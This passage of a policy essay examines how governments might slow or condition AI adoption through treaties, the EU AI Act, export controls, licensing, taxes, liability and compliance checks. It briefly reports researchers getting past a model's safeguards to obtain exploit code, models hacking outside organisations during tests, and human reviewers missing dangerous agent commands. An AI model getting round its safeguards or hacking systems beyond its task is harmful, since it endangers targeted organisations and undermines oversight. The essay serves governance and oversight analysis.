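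Ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention has been slow. Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов'язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reports that the European Parliament approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. In May 2026, El Español's *La UE cambia las normas* reported that the EU had ratified the convention, though the article's summary loosely credits Spain. The treaty takes effect only after five parties have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

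The convention covers public bodies and the companies that act for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the same duties or deal with the risks in its own way. The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments must take measures in proportion to how severe and how likely the harm is, protect elections, and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. They must also assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. This last duty is the closest to a rule on pace among the commitments between governments in the table, but it is weak, because a government that considers a moratorium on automated benefit decisions, for example, and rejects it has done what the treaty requires.

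In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel, neither of which has the power to restrict anyone. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, and 163 sent delegations, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The American official who spoke at the meeting emphasised adoption and economic growth. The panel has 40 members, and its co-chairs make no policy recommendations because they think advice would politicise its evidence.

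That evidence could still help with pacing, since governments can't agree to slow a harm that they measure differently. But the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Tony Oweke, who helped create both bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that governments can't review the bodies' powers before 2027 or 2028. Member states may propose a General Assembly resolution on AI at any time, but such resolutions don't bind them.

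The September declaration drew more attention. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, though news reports often describe it as a 22-country declaration. The leaders want companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory tests before deployment, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

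None of this is binding. The leaders created no agency, defined no thresholds and set up no testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The United States and China, which have nearly all the frontier labs, did not sign at the launch, though Stubb hoped they would join later. Britain and France did not sign either. Støre said the most advanced models should develop at a speed that lets people keep control of them, but the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to Infocom.

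Ireland and Singapore, the home countries of the two hypothetical payments companies, both signed. Mandatory testing might delay the next model either company buys, but the leaders did not ask for limits on what an agent may do on a live payment system once the model is on sale.

France followed in November with its own text. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which Canada also published as a joint declaration, commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It aims to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption" and lists the wide adoption of AI among the things to encourage. For these governments, safety is partly a way to get more people to use AI. They have reason to think so, because companies do hold back when they don't trust a system, as the surveys of developers found. But if the Paris Call works as they hope, it will probably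 speed up adoption.

### What did Trump and Xi agree?

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have discussed AI at the highest level three times in 2026. During Trump's visit to China in May, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

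An incident channel could matter for deployment only after something has gone wrong. If a Chinese bank's faulty agent disrupted an American payment network, officials on both sides would know whom to call. But the channel gives neither government a say over whether the bank should have let the agent send orders.

The November understanding is the only one that directly limits a use of AI. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This promise is broader than the one Xi and President Joe Biden made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

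However, VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but no limits on military systems. Nobody has explained what counts as a major operation. It is also unclear whether a commander must confirm each strike or can approve a whole operation once. On the loosest reading, an officer who approves a long list of machine-picked targets is "involved". The experiment in which paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands suggests that such approval can be a weak safeguard. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

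The understanding may still have some value, because it gives officials on each side an argument against removing people from decisions and requires almost nothing of either government. But Bessent said it would not affect the competition between the two countries, and Washington was tightening its controls on AI chips that same week.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not say what they would cover or when negotiations would begin. He attacked globalist regulation on the same trip, and the two statements are consistent only if the guardrails turn out to be a narrow agreement between two countries. Such an agreement could be useful for weapons or the most dangerous models, but it is unlikely to cover how an insurer in Ohio or Guangdong uses a chatbot.

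### The EU's rules for companies that use AI

The EU AI Act goes much further than any of these agreements. It applies in 27 countries and binds deployers as well as providers, and regulators can fine those who break it. It is an EU law rather than a treaty between rivals, but it's the best working example of countries regulating the use of AI together.

The Act sorts uses by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring and inferring employees' emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons). It classes others as high-risk, including selecting job applicants, grading students, and deciding who gets credit or public benefits. Most duties on deployers concern these high-risk uses.

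Suppose the Irish payments company starts to offer loans and buys an AI system to score applicants. Before using the system, the company must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and notify the regulator of the results. The company must follow the provider's instructions, check that its input data suit the purpose, and have trained people with the authority to intervene oversee the system. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that AI plays a part in the decision. If the company has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer that uses a high-risk system on its staff must tell the workers and their representatives first. A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

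Most of these requirements would probably not apply to the same company's coding agents. The high-risk list focuses on decisions about people and on the safety of infrastructure such as electricity and road traffic, and an agent that changes payment software doesn't obviously belong to either group. The world's most demanding law on AI use might therefore place a dozen conditions on a credit score but very few on an agent that can delete the ledger. Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, fills part of the gap. Since January 2025, it has required financial companies to record, test and approve changes to their computer systems, with no exception for changes written by AI agents.

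The EU AI Act's duties take effect in stages. The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by 16 months in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws.

| From | What applies to deployers |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as inferring employees' emotions |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to disclose deepfakes and to tell people when a system analyses their emotions |
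| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The rules mostly set conditions on adoption and don't limit its speed. A company that meets them can roll out AI to every department on the same day, and deployers don't need a licence. The bans stop some uses completely. Meeting the conditions also takes time and money, which probably delays a cautious bank by some months and may put off a small firm that can't afford a lawyer. Conditions can also speed up adoption, since a company that was waiting to learn what the law expects may go ahead once it knows.

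The delay in the high-risk rules gives companies a reason to launch systems before the rules apply. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless someone significantly changes their design afterwards. A provider and its customers therefore face lighter duties if a hiring tool launches in November 2027 than if it launches a month later. Public authorities get a longer transition but no permanent exemption.

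Oversight by trained people may also achieve less than legislators hoped. The Act requires providers to design systems with people's tendency to trust machines too much in mind, which is more than most company policies do. But at the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined because the work grew beyond what the reviewers could handle, and a legal duty to appoint overseers won't by itself ensure that they have enough time.

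### Do foreign companies follow the EU's rules?

Many companies outside the EU are legally required to follow the EU's AI Act. It applies to any provider that sells its system in the EU, wherever the provider is based, and to a foreign deployer if the use of its system's output in the EU affects people there. A Singapore payments company that scores loan applicants in Dublin owes them the same duties as an Irish rival would, but the Act doesn't apply when the company scores applicants in Jakarta.

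It's too early to know whether foreign deployers will comply, because the most important duties haven't taken effect. How model makers have responded so far is a partial guide. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help them meet the Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the law still applies to both. Most large foreign companies seem to prefer some cooperation to losing a market of around 450 million people.

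Rules in a single market can also delay adoption, even when no one sets out to slow it. In June 2024 Meta suspended the European launch of its AI assistant after the Irish data protection regulator objected to its plan to train models on users' posts. The obstacle was privacy law, not the AI Act. Meta launched a limited version in March 2025, about nine months later.

Pressure from abroad can weaken the rules too. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the EU's recent shift from safety towards competitiveness to industry lobbying, fear of an American backlash and a need for growth. The EU's size made it better able to resist that pressure than Ireland alone, but it still postponed its most important duties on deployers.

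### Can existing forums act in time?

In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits can fix any of this. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has little reason to accept limits from abroad. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights. Middle powers are trying to catch up, and international institutions can't enforce anything against the United States or China. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that binding coordination is close to impossible until the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore, which may take a crisis.

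Governments agreed on nuclear safety norms after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and on stricter capital rules for banks after the financial crisis of 2008, although experts had understood both dangers for years. But crises don't reliably produce good rules. The response to COVID-19, for example, was disjointed. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare before a crisis by drafting treaties they could adopt quickly, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, and giving national AI safety institutes formal powers to respond. They also want technical means of shutting models down.

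The summer of 2026 was a small test of the argument they had published in March. After the OpenAI incident in July, Anthropic and Meta reported that their own models had also hacked outside organisations during tests. By the end of September, 22 leaders had signed a declaration that referred to such incidents, and the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel. Governments can clearly act within weeks when alarmed, but they produced only talk and a contact point, so either the incidents were too small to overcome the obstacles, or alarm alone isn't enough.

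Unlike Chatham House, Kerry and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to wait for a single grand agreement. They argue that a loose network of forums, standards bodies and coalitions can respond faster, because some members can move ahead while others are stuck. If one forum fails, the others can carry on. They compare this network to the internet, which has no central government and runs on standards that many separate organisations maintain. They accept, though, that no broad agreement on military uses is possible until the United States and China agree.

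Turbov offers some evidence that such a network is already forming. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the African Union, the G20 and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and found that they were converging on similar goals by different means. On transparency, for example, Asia-Pacific economies tend to have officials authorise a system before use, while ASEAN relies on telling citizens when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov proposes that countries accept each other's different rules when they protect people equally well. That would make cooperation among regulators much easier, and it requires no treaty. But similar policy documents don't show that governments enforce similar rules, and Turbov doesn't list a slower rollout among the shared goals.

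The comparison with the internet also fails on enforcement, which matters most for pacing. Nearly everyone gains from using the same internet standard, and a company that invents its own only cuts itself off, so no one has to enforce the standards. Limits on the use of AI can need enforcement, because a company may gain by breaking them. A network of forums is well suited to problems where nearly everyone gains from cooperating, such as sharing incident reports, which Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute also recommends as a task for the UN. To enforce limits on use, the network would need some way to penalize violations. A payment network already has one, since its members can refuse to connect a bank that lets agents send orders unchecked.

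## Which rules could slow the use of AI, and could compliance be checked?

Many other rules, like those of a payment network, depend on someone being able to refuse companies something. A provider can refuse access to a model, a government can refuse a licence, and an insurer can refuse cover. The rules differ in how easily companies can get round a refusal and in whether anyone would notice if they did.

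### Access through a provider

A provider can release a model in stages, first to vetted customers and later to everyone. It can also check who its customers are and what they want the model for, as banks do. Rules requiring these steps would bind only a few companies, so they would be comparatively easy to enforce, and they would slow use by making most customers wait. Some labs already stage their releases by choice. The US government has also asked for staged releases, and in June 2026 OpenAI had to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The weakness of such rules is that customers who have to wait can go to another provider.

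The harshest use of this instrument so far came that same month. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company not to let any foreign national use either version without a licence, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

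The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, attackers could have used other models for almost everything the order blocked.

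The Commerce Department restored access in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models.

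The order was legally novel. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might also need controls on internal tools and agents that automatically send requests to a restricted model. The Irish payments company would have to find every agent that calls the model before it could know whether it was complying.

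Foreign customers lost access to the two models for 19 days. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The order may have had more effect on foreign companies' expectations. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called it "a massive wake-up call" in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). Businesses around the world began to reconsider their dependence on American models, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026).

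Some of them may have moved to Chinese models. On OpenRouter, use of Chinese models reached 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June, more than double the level at the end of May and 78% more than American models, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. But the order can't explain all of that increase. The four most-used models on OpenRouter were already Chinese the week the government issued it, Fortune (2026) reported. In mid-June, Z.ai released a strong new model, GLM-5.2, which cost about a twentieth as much per token as Anthropic's latest. Coinbase, which moved much of its work to Chinese models, credited the switch and other steps with cutting its AI bill nearly in half.

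Spending data suggest a much smaller shift. Among American businesses that pay for AI through the card company Ramp, the share that paid for services offering open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune (2026). The order most likely sped up a shift that price had already started.

An agreement on staged release would need a common test for when to hold a model back, and none existed in June. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate each failure by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June finding would probably have scored low on the first measure.

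### Chips and rented computers

Limits on chips apply to manufacturers and exporters, and since November 2026 also to data centres. A company that can't buy advanced chips can rent them in another country and use them over the internet. The November rule goes much further than an American rule from January, which required buyers of certain chips licensed for China to screen their customers for unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026).

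Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers of advanced American chips need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in certain countries more than a set amount of computing power. The countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of a chip's power, which is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

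Data centres that share workloads count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a job between two buildings. Suppliers must ask for evidence that a data centre checks who owns its customers and treat a refusal as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that an operator can be liable even if it had no part in importing the chips. But the firm doubts that existing law gives the department all of this authority. The rule also covers computing power that someone else uses to train or supply models for the restricted companies, but it exempts systems that only recommend products or content, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

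Operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, so it is too early to measure the effect. Analysts expect the main effect to be on training. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the limits would mainly affect the large training runs behind flagship models. A company in Germany that runs a downloaded copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 lost nothing on 19 November, but it may get the next version late.

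Another part of the rule could slow use more directly by requiring a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. If the Singapore payments company wants to buy servers for its own agents, its supplier now has to apply for a US licence. The company could instead rent servers in an American cloud provider's Singapore data centre, since that provider's chips are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The rule may therefore move the company's agents onto an American provider's servers without reducing the number of agents.

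### Models that anyone can download

A limit on open weights applies to the developer and must take effect before the weights are published. It slows use by companies that want to run a model themselves to save money or keep their data private.

China proposed such a limit on 16 October 2026. Its draft covers 23 AI technologies. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or other core technology if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best on measures such as performance or use. When the ministries published the draft, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold and only four had reached the parameter threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Alibaba plans models several times larger, so the parameter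 threshold would cover more Chinese models over time.

According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban exports of models trained on data that China considers vital to its security, AI with strong hacking abilities, and advanced agents for sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure, the military and core government work. It would require a licence to export other leading agents. The draft is unusual because it controls agents by what they can do and where they will work, as well as by the size of the underlying model.

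China's planned AI export curbs have large exceptions. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports could get automatic licences. Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through apps, websites and online services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Installing a restricted model on servers overseas would count as an export, though a Chinese provider that owns those servers might get an automatic licence.

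China's draft AI export controls have so far had little visible effect on the use of Chinese models abroad. According to a state-linked account quoted by Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, only a registration requirement is in force, and DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed it and may release and license their models overseas. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, expects uncertainty about future releases for businesses in India that build on Chinese models. ChinaTalk points out that labs have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, so the draft could increase the supply in the short run.

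None of the three measures was meant to slow adoption itself, and the two governments disagree about what an export is. In June the United States treated a foreigner's remote use of a model as an export, while China would control only the transfer of the model itself. China's approach could move foreign companies from owning copies of models to using services that a Chinese provider could later cut off. Any agreement that limited "use abroad" would first have to define an export, because a Singapore company could be an ordinary customer under one country's rules and a recipient of controlled technology under the other's.

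### Licences, agent identification and approval

Governments can also regulate how AI is used, regardless of where the model came from. A licensing requirement binds the deployer and slows use until the deployer has shown that its system is safe enough. The clearest working example is driverless cars in California, which need a permit to run on public roads. In October 2023 the state suspended the permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had to take its driverless cars off the state's roads immediately, while its competitor Waymo kept operating.

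That worked because a car is easy to see. An AI agent that changes payment software is hard to spot, and a company could describe it as an ordinary script. Companies can also avoid a licence if they can deliver the same service from another country. Avoiding it is harder when the licence is required for something they can't get elsewhere, such as access to a country's roads, hospitals or payment system.

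Agent identification makes this kind of condition easier to enforce. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed that agents carry identifiers so that others know what they are dealing with. A payment network could then accept orders only from agents whose operator it knows, and could block one faulty agent without blocking the whole bank. The main gap is an agent that uses a person's ordinary login, because the network can identify only the person. Identification may also speed up adoption. In October 2025, Visa introduced a scheme that lets online shops recognise approved shopping agents, with the aim of getting more shops to accept them.

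Requiring human approval slows an AI agent's individual actions rather than the decision to adopt it. Anthropic's paid testers missed many dangerous commands, so approval shouldn't be the only safeguard. A rule could make approval more meaningful by limiting how often companies ask for it. For example, an agent could make small, reversible changes freely and ask a person only about the few changes that nobody can undo. But someone would have to define the irreversible changes for each kind of system, which a treaty can't do well.

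### Taxes and reserved jobs

In August 2026 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, proposed a tax on tokens as one of two ways to slow the replacement of workers. The tax would make replacing people more expensive and raise money for those who lose their jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Pringle (2026) also presents it as a deterrent, and The National (2026) reports that Gates wants it to slow the speed at which firms replace people.

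A token tax would have to be very high to stop companies from replacing staff with AI. Suppose a clerk costs $50,000 a year, and an agent could do the same work with 3 billion tokens at $1 per million, or $3,000. A tax of 100% would raise the agent's cost to $6,000, and the company would still save $44,000 by replacing the clerk. The tax would have to be almost 16 times the price of the tokens to remove the saving. A lower tax would affect jobs where a worker and an agent already cost about the same, and it would discourage uses that are barely worth their price, such as unnecessary email summaries. It would also fall equally on a company that uses AI to replace staff and one that uses it to look for new drugs, unlike the tax on automated tasks in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

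A flat tax of $1 per million tokens would add 20% to the price of a model that costs $5 per million, but about 700% to the price of one that costs $0.14, so it would push customers from cheap models towards expensive ones. Governments could collect the tax from foreign providers, much as the EU collects value added tax on digital services sold from abroad. But companies that run open-weight models on their own servers buy no tokens, so there would be no sale to tax. A tax on chips or their electricity would reach those companies, but it would apply equally to scientific simulations and chatbots.

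Gates's other proposal is "Human Reserved" work, meaning jobs or tasks that a society keeps for people even when AI could do them. He compares it loosely to a nature reserve, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026). His examples include childcare and jury service, as The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens* reports. Such a rule would bind employers and public bodies, and it would stop AI adoption altogether in the reserved work.

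Since August 2025, Illinois has reserved therapy for human therapists by banning companies from offering it through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The ban is easy to enforce against a company that advertises an AI therapist, but it doesn't stop people from describing their problems to a general chatbot, which may well be more common. An employer could also keep a person in a reserved job while AI does most of the work, so a law would have to reserve tasks as well as job titles. A country could reserve childcare or jury service for people without a treaty, because neither faces competition from abroad.

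### Liability and insurance

Liability for harm slows the use of AI without requiring officials to set the pace. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when an AI accident could easily have been far worse, and that governments require insurance for dangerous AI activities. His proposals mainly address the risk of catastrophe, where ordinary damages would come too late.

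The EU's new product liability law takes effect on 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer for injuries and damage to their private property. The law doesn't cover a company's own business losses. If a coding agent deleted the Irish company's ledger, the company would have to rely on its contract with the provider, which probably limits what the provider owes.

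Insurers could have more influence on such a company than the courts, because they decide whether to cover it before anything has gone wrong. Verisk, whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company whose insurer adopts one must bear the risk itself, find another insurer or deny the agent access to the ledger. But insurance works badly where losses are new and hard to price. Insurers may at first refuse to cover safe uses along with dangerous ones, and competition may later lead them to cover both.

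### Why training is easier to see than use

Most of these rules need somebody to check compliance, and training leaves physical evidence that is hard to hide. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in China's draft, would keep about 32,000 H100 chips busy for three months if each ran at about 40% of its maximum speed. The chips and their servers alone would need about 40 megawatts of electricity. The chips also need fast connections to each other, which favours keeping them at one site or a few nearby sites. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect forbidden training and undeclared data centres, including satellite images, electricity monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers.

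Inspectors might be able to check what a declared training run did, using a method Yonadav Shavit described in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights during training, and the developer would keep a record of the training data and settings. An inspector could later repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether the result matched the fingerprint. A developer who had secretly trained something else would have to invent a false training history consistent with the fingerprints, which would be very hard.

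Inference doesn't require this concentration. A company can split a million requests among a thousand sites because one customer's request rarely depends on another's. Each site looks like an ordinary server room. Even an inspector who could see the requests would have trouble telling which ones broke the rules. The same instruction can change account balances in a test copy of a payment system or in the real one, depending on a server address stored in a separate file.

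The distinction between training and inference is also less clear than it used to be. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and reinforcing the successful attempts. Producing those attempts is inference, so a data centre that claims to serve customers could be doing part of a training run. Anyone who wants to restrict training but permit use therefore needs some information about inference too.

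### How many agents fit on one server?

Published speeds allow a rough estimate of how many AI agents one server could support. In January 2025 Nvidia reported that a server with eight H200 chips could run DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, at up to 3,872 tokens per second across all its users. DeepSeek's own service gave each user about 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words, per second. At that speed, one server could support 193 agents writing at once (3,872 ÷ 20).

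This is a peak figure. Coding agents read long files before they write, which takes up memory and processing time. If this cut the server's output to a quarter, the server would still support 48 agents. But agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to run, so more of them could share the server than estimated here.

| Hardware | What it corresponds to | Agents at the published peak | Agents at a quarter of the peak |
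|---|---|---|---|
| 1 server, 8 chips | A machine room in an office | 193 | 48 |
| 2 servers, 16 chips | The most that may go unmonitored in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement | 387 | 96 |
| 93 servers, 744 chips | Just below the limit in the American remote-access rule | about 18,000 | about 4,500 |

A threshold low enough to restrict training can still allow a lot of use. A payments company with 150 engineers, each running one agent, would need between one and four servers, so even the strictest limit in the table might not cover it. Under the American rule, a data centre could run thousands of agents for a Chinese company without a licence, although 750 chips would need more than ten years to finish a training run of 10^26 operations.

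These figures could be too low for a large operator. On one day in February 2025, DeepSeek generated about 8,600 tokens per second per server by spreading its model across many machines. It produced 168 billion tokens that day on an average of about 227 eight-chip servers. At that rate, 93 servers would support about 40,000 agents. The largest open-weight models of 2026 have several times as many parameters as R1 and may not fit on one such server. But a company can run fairly recent agents without a model that large. Z.ai built its GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, on a model with 750 billion parameters, close to R1's size.

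If a government set the threshold at one server, it would have to register and inspect universities, hospitals, film studios and thousands of ordinary companies, and it would still miss some smaller models that run on a good desktop computer. Inspections would increase much faster than the risky use they uncovered.

### What inspectors could learn about inference

Researchers have recently been more optimistic about checking compliance at large data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, examines how countries could check rules on both development and deployment, such as a ban on widely deploying a powerful model before testing it. It describes six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features inside chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblower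 programmes. If one approach failed, the others might still catch a violation.

The study concludes that this could eventually work, but that many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined opponent. It covers only operations that use thousands of advanced chips. All three rows of the table fall below that threshold, so even if the research succeeds completely, much of ordinary business use will not be covered.

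Within a monitored data centre, an inspector could check inference by repeating some of it. The operator would keep a sealed log of requests and answers, and a trusted machine would rerun a random sample to check whether the declared model gives the same answers. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the same model's answers don't always match exactly. *DiFR* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, shows how to tell these harmless differences from signs of a different or altered model. Such checks could confirm that a provider runs only an approved model, but not how its customers use the answers.

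Inspectors can also sample requests to look for forbidden ones, if they can recognise them. If 1% of requests break a rule, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). If one request in 100,000 breaks it, the same chance requires a sample of about 300,000. Sampling therefore suits rules about widespread practices, such as running an unapproved model for all customers, but is a poor way to find rare violations, such as a single command that empties an account.

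Privacy makes checking compliance even harder, because the log would contain medical questions, business plans and perhaps government secrets, and no country would let a rival's inspectors read them. An automated system could search the log and report only whether it found a violation, but both countries would have to trust the system, and neither would want the other to build it.

### Checking the companies that use AI

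For most business uses, it makes more sense to check the company using AI than the computers running it. A payment system, for example, keeps its own record of accounts, permissions and changes, so an auditor can find out who is able to change it without knowing where a model runs. The auditor could ask the company for a list of its agents and compare it with that record. If an engineer's account makes changes every few seconds all night, the auditor would have reason to ask whether an agent is using it.

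Auditors could also test whether human reviewers stop dangerous commands, which a written policy can't show. They could plant harmless imitations of such commands among the requests, as Anthropic did in its study of paid testers, and count how many the reviewers stop. A company whose reviewers let most of them through would fail, even if it had a signed approval for every change. No law appears to require this test.

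Such audits are expensive, so a government would start with large deployers and those whose mistakes could spread. That approach would miss many small firms, as well as employees who use their own tools, except where those tools interact with a system that keeps records.

Incident reporting costs less and covers more companies. Finance has the most developed system. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank or payments company must send its supervisor a first notice within four hours of deciding that a computer incident is major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. An update is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the update. These deadlines would probably already apply if an AI agent at the Irish company paid thousands of suppliers twice, because the duty to report doesn't depend on what caused the incident.

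That breadth also makes AI's role in incidents hard to study. The standard categories of cause include process failures, system failures and human error, and a faulty AI agent that an engineer approved could fit any of them. Supervisors would need to ask whether an agent took part, how much freedom it had, and whether a person had approved the action. They would also need to know how many agents companies run, since twice as many incidents among four times as many agents would mean the incident rate had halved. Companies also report less when they expect a penalty for it, so supervisors might do better to penalize failure to report more heavily than honest mistakes.

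Countries already have a common, voluntary format for sharing such reports. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies including the United States and China, published it in April 2025 for operational incidents at financial firms. Adding a few questions about AI agents would be a modest change and would give governments comparable evidence on which uses cause problems before they tried to negotiate limits.

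Financial supervisors can also act on what they learn by ordering a bank to fix its controls, fining it or, as a last resort, withdrawing its licence. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which financial companies would keep an inventory of their AI systems, judge the risk of each and match their controls to it. The guidelines would apply to the Irish company's rival whether it rented a closed model or ran an open one in its own office.

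Some financial rules control automated actions regardless of what produced them. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and the company lost over $460 million. Regulators later fined Knight $12 million for breaking a rule that requires brokers to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders before they reach the market. A similar limit on payments would apply whether an AI agent, an old script or an employee made them. It would be much easier to check than a limit on AI, because an inspector could send a test payment above the limit and see whether the system stopped it.

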